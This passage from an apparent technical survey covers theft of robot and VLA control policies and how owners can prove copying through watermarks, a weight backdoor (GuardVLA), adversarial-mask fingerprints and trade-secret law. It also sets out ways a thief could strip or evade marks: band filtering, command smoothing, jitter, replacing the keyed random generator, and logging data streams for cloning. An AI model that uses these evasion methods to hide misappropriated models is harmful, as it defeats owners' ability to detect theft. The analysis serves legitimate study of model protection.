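According to the report's detailed results, the layer tied to the hardware prevented complete decryption of the configuration files, although the abstract's mention of fixed keys that allow "offline configuration decryption" suggests that the auditor read them. The audit shows that an owner can't rely on a key shared by a whole product line. It doesn't show that anyone can steal a G1's walking policy, because the files were for the robot's software services and weren't the parameters of a policy.

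The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a security benchmark for four-legged robots. Spot's software has cryptographic signatures that reveal changes, which protect against tampering but don't keep the software secret. Each robot also has its own encryption key, so an attacker who breaks into one can't use its key on the others. But all robots of one model may run the same policy, in which case a thief needs to break into only one, which they can buy and take apart.

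The robot also has to decrypt the policy to run it, so the parameters will be somewhere in its memory. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* covers methods that scramble a model's parameters to make them harder to extract, and warns that these may need special hardware or careful design to avoid losing performance.

Even if a file is perfectly protected, someone with enough access can still read the robot's other data. Mayoral-Vilches found more than 40 active data streams on the G1, including video and the robot's estimate of its own movement. An attacker who could log such streams, along with the motor commands, would have recordings for behavioural cloning without decrypting the file.

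## Watermarks and fingerprints for proving a copy

An owner who can't stop people from copying a policy may still want to prove that a rival's robot runs a copy. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the owner adds to the policy's behaviour for this purpose. A *fingerprint* is a test that identifies a policy by traits it already has.

The rival may be running the owner's software, perhaps after fine-tuning it, or a new network trained on recordings of the owner's robot. Most published tests cover only the first case. To help in the second, a mark has to pass into a copy trained only on ordinary behaviour. A copy learns regularities in its data, so the marked behaviour must be common in the recordings and depend on something the copier also recorded.

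### Secret answers to impossible states

In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) designed a watermark to catch people who take a policy's parameters. Their CartPole version uses a loop of four secret states, with the cart 5 units from the centre and the pole leaning 25 degrees, just outside the ranges the task allows. The right push in each state leads to the next one and earns a point, while a wrong push loses a point and ends the episode. During training, the policy played an episode in the loop after every ten ordinary games.

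The owner checks a suspect policy by feeding it the secret states. The marked policy scored the maximum of 500 both in the loop and in ordinary CartPole. Three unmarked policies also scored 500 in ordinary CartPole but averaged between 1.4 and 2.8 in the loop.

The gap is large, but the loop requires only four answers, each left or right. If an unmarked policy always gives the same answer in the same state, and each answer has an even chance of matching the loop, one such policy in 16 would follow the loop forever by luck. A longer loop would make such chance matches rarer but require more training.

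Chen and colleagues found that imitation removes this mark. They also proposed a different design in 2021, which Amir and colleagues describe as enforcing secret actions in particular safe states. A copier could record some of these actions, but if the states were rare, a copy would have few examples to learn from.

### A signal in the robot's own randomness

Amir and colleagues wanted a mark that an auditor could detect from a distance, using only measurements of how the robot moves. Their method, Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), requires a policy that is partly random. Many policies trained by reinforcement learning compute a preferred action and add noise:

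$$a_k = \mu(o_k) + \Sigma(o_k)\,\epsilon_k$$

Here $o_k$ is the observation at step $k$, $\mu$ gives the preferred action and $\Sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The numbers $\epsilon_k$ follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and are independent of one another. CoNoCo replaces them with a series $W_k$ that anyone with a secret seed can regenerate. The seed produces a long list of random-looking numbers $X_k$, and a filter then concentrates their energy in a secret frequency band:

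$$W_k = \frac{\sum_j h_j X_{k-j}}{\sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

where the weights $h_j$ describe the filter. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and the denominator restores its variance to 1. Each $W_k$ therefore has the same distribution as the $\epsilon_k$ it replaces.

But successive values are no longer independent. With the simplest filter, $W_k = (X_k + X_{k-1})/\sqrt2$, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5. Amir and colleagues acknowledge this but conclude that the probability of each action given the observation stays exactly the same. That doesn't follow if the noise affects what the robot observes next. The robot's current speed reflects the last few values of the noise, so it gives some information about the next one.

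The correlation can also affect performance. On a simulated pendulum, a band from 1.2 to 2.49 Hz interfered with the policy, and Amir and colleagues had to move the band to 0.1 to 1.5 Hz.

To detect the mark, the auditor regenerates $W$ and compares it with the robot's measured motion $G$, using a quantity called coherency. This works like a correlation coefficient for a single frequency $f$:

$$|C(f)| = \frac{|S_{WG}(f)|}{\sqrt{S_{WW}(f)\,S_{GG}(f)}}$$

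$S_{WW}$ and $S_{GG}$ are the power of each signal at that frequency, and $S_{WG}$ measures how much they vary together. If the robot's mechanics make the signal ten times weaker at some frequency, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know how torque becomes speed, as long as the relationship is linear and doesn't change over time, which is only approximately true of real robots.

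If $q$ is the power of the watermark in the measured motion divided by the power of everything else at that frequency, then $|C|^2 = q/(q+1)$. At $q = 1$ the coherency is 0.71, and at $q = 0.1$ it is still 0.30.

The auditor often doesn't know how many commands the robot issues per second, so the detector tries a range of rates, stretches $W$ to fit each one, and keeps the highest average coherency in the secret band. If the recording begins after the robot starts, an extra step finds the starting point.

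### From motion capture to video

Amir and colleagues tested CoNoCo on a physical RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot, as it drove to random targets. They used motion capture to make 40 pairs of recordings, each pair with one marked and one unmarked recording. Each recording lasted 50 seconds and covered about 1,000 commands. Tests on simulated robots used 100 pairs. They also tested detection from video, using rendered images of simulated robots with a fixed camera and an unobstructed view.

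They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a marked recording scores higher than an unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. They report near-perfect detection on the simulated tasks, including from video, and strong detection on the physical robot. In most environments, detection levelled off by about 1,000 commands. They took measurements about five times as often as the robot received commands, or 100 measurements a second for the RoboMaster, but they say other ratios gave similar results.

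These tests are too small to establish a low rate of false accusations. Even if none of 40 unmarked recordings had set off the detector, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

Amir and colleagues also tried to remove the mark. In a simulated running task, they added noise until it overwhelmed the policy's own commands, but the mark was still detectable. On the pendulum, much less noise hid the mark but also ruined the policy. An attacker can't learn an opposing signal to interfere with the mark, because nobody can predict $W$ without the seed.

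Filtering out the secret band is a more serious threat. Amir and colleagues argue that this would damage the policy's behaviour, but they tested it on an artificial signal with 60% of its content inside the band. They also advise owners to choose a band that the policy hardly uses, and a thief could filter out such a band with little effect on behaviour. Liu and colleagues tried a filter on a related mark, made of sine waves between 1 and 2 Hz added to a robot's commands. The filter changed the commands only slightly, but at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, detection from one episode fell from 82% to 17% for one model and from 95% to 18% for another.

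### A keyed seed in larger models

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a mark for vision-language-action (VLA) models and for world-action models, which first predict how the scene will change and then work out the action. Many of these models draw a list of random numbers $z$ before each chunk of actions and convert it into movements. The owner mixes this list with another, $r$, that a secret key generates:

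$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta r$$

If $z$ and $r$ are independent and normal with variance 1, so is $z'$, because $(1-\beta^2) + \beta^2 = 1$. The model then spreads the mark over the whole movement, leaving no narrow frequency band to filter out. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 1, so the key determined the entire list, in up to five chunks per episode. However, Liu and colleagues say that the keyed list contained four tones between 1 and 2 Hz. These would make its values correlated, but their argument that the mark is invisible assumes the values are independent.

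To check a suspect robot, the owner records the commands that reach its motors and searches for the random numbers that would make the owner's model produce them:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|F(z;o) - y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|^2$$

Here $y$ is the recorded chunk and $F(z;o)$ is the model's commands for observation $o$. The constant $\sigma$ sets how closely the answer must fit the recording, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids unlikely values of $z$. The formula also requires the images and instruction the suspect received, although Liu and colleagues describe an audit that records only commands.

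The owner then measures how well $\hat z$ matches the secret list. Some episodes give high scores for any key, so the owner also tries 32 decoy keys, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. The owner adds up the results over several episodes to get the final score. In one test with 16 episodes, the correct key averaged 38.6, while only one wrong key in a thousand reached 11.8.

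Liu and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and LingBot-VA, each on two sets of simulated tasks. They detected the mark every time in all four combinations, using 16 episodes and a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. The mark changed the models' success rates by no more than seven percentage points, with no consistent loss. On unmarked models, the same threshold gave false alarm rates of at most 1% in three combinations and 2.4% in the fourth.

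An owner can also give each customer a different key. The method always identified the right key from a list of 33 after 16 episodes.

The mark remained fully detectable after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models. Removing 30% of the weights in the part of π0.5 that produces actions reduced detection to 56% on two-armed tasks, but 64 episodes restored it to 100%. In all these tests, the modified models still drew their random numbers from the owner's keyed generator. A thief who can fine-tune a stolen model can usually replace the generator too, which removes the mark without any training. The same applies to CoNoCo, so both methods are better suited to a sealed package that a customer can run but not open.

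Even that customer can sometimes hide the mark. On one set of tasks, strongly smoothing π0.5's commands left its success rate near 95% but reduced detection to 9%, even with 64 episodes. Adding random jitter to the commands reduced detection to 17%.

### A backdoor in the weights

GuardVLA, which Sun and colleagues proposed in May 2026, puts its mark in the model's weights instead. The owner either hides a fixed message in the training images as a faint pattern or warps the images slightly, then fine-tunes the model on them. In normal use, the robot behaves like an unmarked one.

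To detect the mark, the owner replaces the suspect model's projector, which converts image features into inputs for the language model, with a specially trained one. The owner also replaces the part that outputs actions with a classifier that estimates the probability that the model has the mark.

On simulated manipulation tasks, the classifier gave marked models an average probability of being marked of at least 99.7%, and unmarked models at most 0.6%. The marked models' success rates were generally within a few percentage points of those of unmarked models. The probability for marked models stayed close to 100% after Sun and colleagues fine-tuned them on different tasks or with one camera view instead of two, and when they stored the weights at much lower precision.

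These false-alarm figures come from many trials of a few models. An early version without the special projector gave a 98% probability to an unmarked model from an official release, because the classifier had learned the peculiarities of the models it trained on. The final version corrected this error, but it needs testing on many models from unrelated developers before anyone uses it to accuse a developer of copying.

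The test also needs access to the suspect model's internal parts, which a rival is unlikely to allow without a court order. The owner's projector might not fit a model with a different design.

### Fingerprints from an agent's weaknesses

Fingerprinting doesn't require the owner to alter a policy before releasing it. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) fingerprints game-playing agents with adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns of small changes that the tester adds to every frame of the game. The owner searches for masks that make the victim policy choose wrong actions but have little effect on other policies trained for the same game.

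To check a suspect agent, the tester applies each of ten masks for 40 steps. A mask counts as evidence of copying if the suspect and the victim choose the same action in at least half of those steps. The tester judges the suspect to be a copy if most of the masks count as evidence. The tester needs to control what the suspect sees but doesn't need its parameters.

Tekgul and Asokan made fingerprints for six victim policies, three for Pong and three for Ms. Pac-Man. Exact copies nearly always agreed with the victim, and none of the independently trained policies received a majority. The table shows the results for modified copies. The last column gives each copy's loss in score as a share of the gap between its original score and the worst possible score.

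| Copied policy | Modification | Masks indicating a copy, out of 10 | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | Fine-tuning | 10 | 0% |
| Pong, DQN | Fine-tuning | 9 | 0% |
| Pong, PPO | Fine-tuning | 9 | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | Fine-tuning | 6 | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | Fine-tuning | 2 | 87% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Fine-tuning | 3 | 51% |
| Pong, DQN | Adversarial training | 0 | 0% |

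Tekgul and Asokan count the two fine-tuned Ms. Pac-Man policies that escaped detection as successes for the method, because the thief ended up with a poor policy. But fine-tuning shouldn't ruin a policy, and a more careful thief might have escaped detection and kept a good policy.

Adversarial training, which teaches a policy to ignore small changes to its input, removed the Pong fingerprint without hurting the policy's performance. An owner can prevent this by training the policy the same way before making the fingerprint's masks. On Pong, a thief who then repeated the training failed to remove the fingerprint.

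A dishonest owner could also falsely accuse an innocent developer by making masks that work on everyone's policies. This succeeded for PPO policies in Pong, where the false masks also matched other independent policies. Tekgul and Asokan suggest that a neutral tester first try the masks on independent policies, and that owners register their fingerprints with a trusted third party.

Fingerprints may be less useful for large robot models. Sun and colleagues tested a different fingerprinting method on them and got a similarity score of 1.000 for the protected model and 0.998 for an unrelated one. Models that have learned the same tasks may produce movements too similar to tell apart.

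### What a clone inherits

None of these methods, when used as its designers recommend, is known to survive behavioural cloning. In Liu and colleagues' copying test, where the student models drew ordinary random numbers, detection was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, although the same mark had survived fine-tuning.

The result makes sense because the secret key changes the random numbers from chunk to chunk, and nothing in the recordings predicts those changes, so the mark is just noise to the student. CoNoCo should fail for the same reason, though Amir and colleagues didn't test this. A clone might learn that the victim's movements contain more energy at certain frequencies, but the detector looks for one particular series, which the clone doesn't generate.

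Sun and colleagues report that GuardVLA's watermark survived "knowledge distillation", but their student started as an exact copy of the marked model and trained for only 400 steps. Its teacher was that same model, so training had little to change. The experiment therefore tests a light modification of stolen weights. A student that started from an unmarked model and learned only from the victim's actions would probably not inherit the mark, because its training data would never include the hidden pattern.

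There is least evidence for adversarial masks. Tekgul and Asokan tried to copy their agents with Chen and colleagues' method but couldn't get good copies, possibly because Chen and colleagues had used simpler tasks. They hope that a copy would share enough of the victim's weaknesses to keep the fingerprint. However, a clone learns from unmasked frames, which don't determine how it will respond to masked ones.

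Liu and colleagues found one kind of mark that clones partly inherit. They made a table of 20, 80 or 160 fixed adjustments to the model's random numbers and used the robot's current state to choose one. The same situation always produced the same slight bias, which the clone could learn. The AUC for detecting the mark in clones was between 0.74 and 0.87.

If these figures describe single episodes, a test combining 16 of them might detect at least 90% of clones with a 1% false-alarm rate, assuming the episodes are independent and the scores roughly normal. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test. They also compared marked students with a clean student, so the results don't show how often the test would flag independently developed policies as copies.

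With this mark, the actions no longer have exactly their original distribution, so a copier may be able to find the pattern and correct for it. The repetition that lets a copy learn the pattern also makes the pattern easier to find. The small table also leaves fewer distinct keys for different customers.

Clones can also inherit ordinary habits, as Xu and colleagues' student apparently did when it let go of objects too early. An owner could look for shared habits in a rival's robot. But another developer who rewarded speed might end up with the same habit, so the owner would need several unusual ones to make a convincing case.

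### What a match could prove in court

A reliable match shows where a policy came from, but the owner also has to show that the rival obtained or used it unlawfully. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue over secrets that someone acquired by "improper means", such as theft, misrepresentation, electronic espionage or breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. But the definition, in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(6)(B), excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition.

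The European Union has a similar rule. Article 3(1)(b) of Directive (EU) 2016/943 permits people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, provided they have no legally valid duty to limit how they acquire a trade secret. Under Recital 16, a contract can create such a duty, although other laws may restrict what contracts can forbid.

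A competitor who bought a robot arm on the open market and cloned its behaviour would therefore have a strong defence against a trade-secret claim in either place, as would someone who filmed a delivery robot from the pavement. An intruder who logged commands from a factory's network, or a thief who copied the parameter file, would not. A mark that showed only that a clone had learned from the owner's robot wouldn't show whether the copier had bought the robot or broken into the network.

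If a customer has agreed not to copy the policy, the owner may have a claim based on the contract. In the EU, a contractual ban on reverse engineering can also remove the legal protection for it, and Article 4(3) makes it unlawful to use a secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use. In the United States, breaking an enforceable promise not to reverse engineer a product is a breach of contract. It is less clear whether this also counts as "improper means", because the statute refers to duties to maintain secrecy.

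If each customer had a separate key, the owner could link a rival's service to the customer who had promised not to resell the software. The owner would still need records showing who received which key, and evidence that nobody had stolen the software from that customer.

The owner must also show that the match isn't a false alarm. Suppose an owner tests 500 robots, five of which run stolen software. A method that finds every stolen copy and has a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten robots, and about half of those would be false alarms. Liu and colleagues say that their guarantees come from experiments, not cryptographic proofs, and warn against relying on them too heavily in legal disputes. An owner could use a first match to justify a more thorough test with a stricter threshold.

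Evidence may be easier to obtain than it seems, because the owner can buy the rival's robot and study it. The same rules that let a competitor study the owner's product allow this, unless the rival's contract forbids it.
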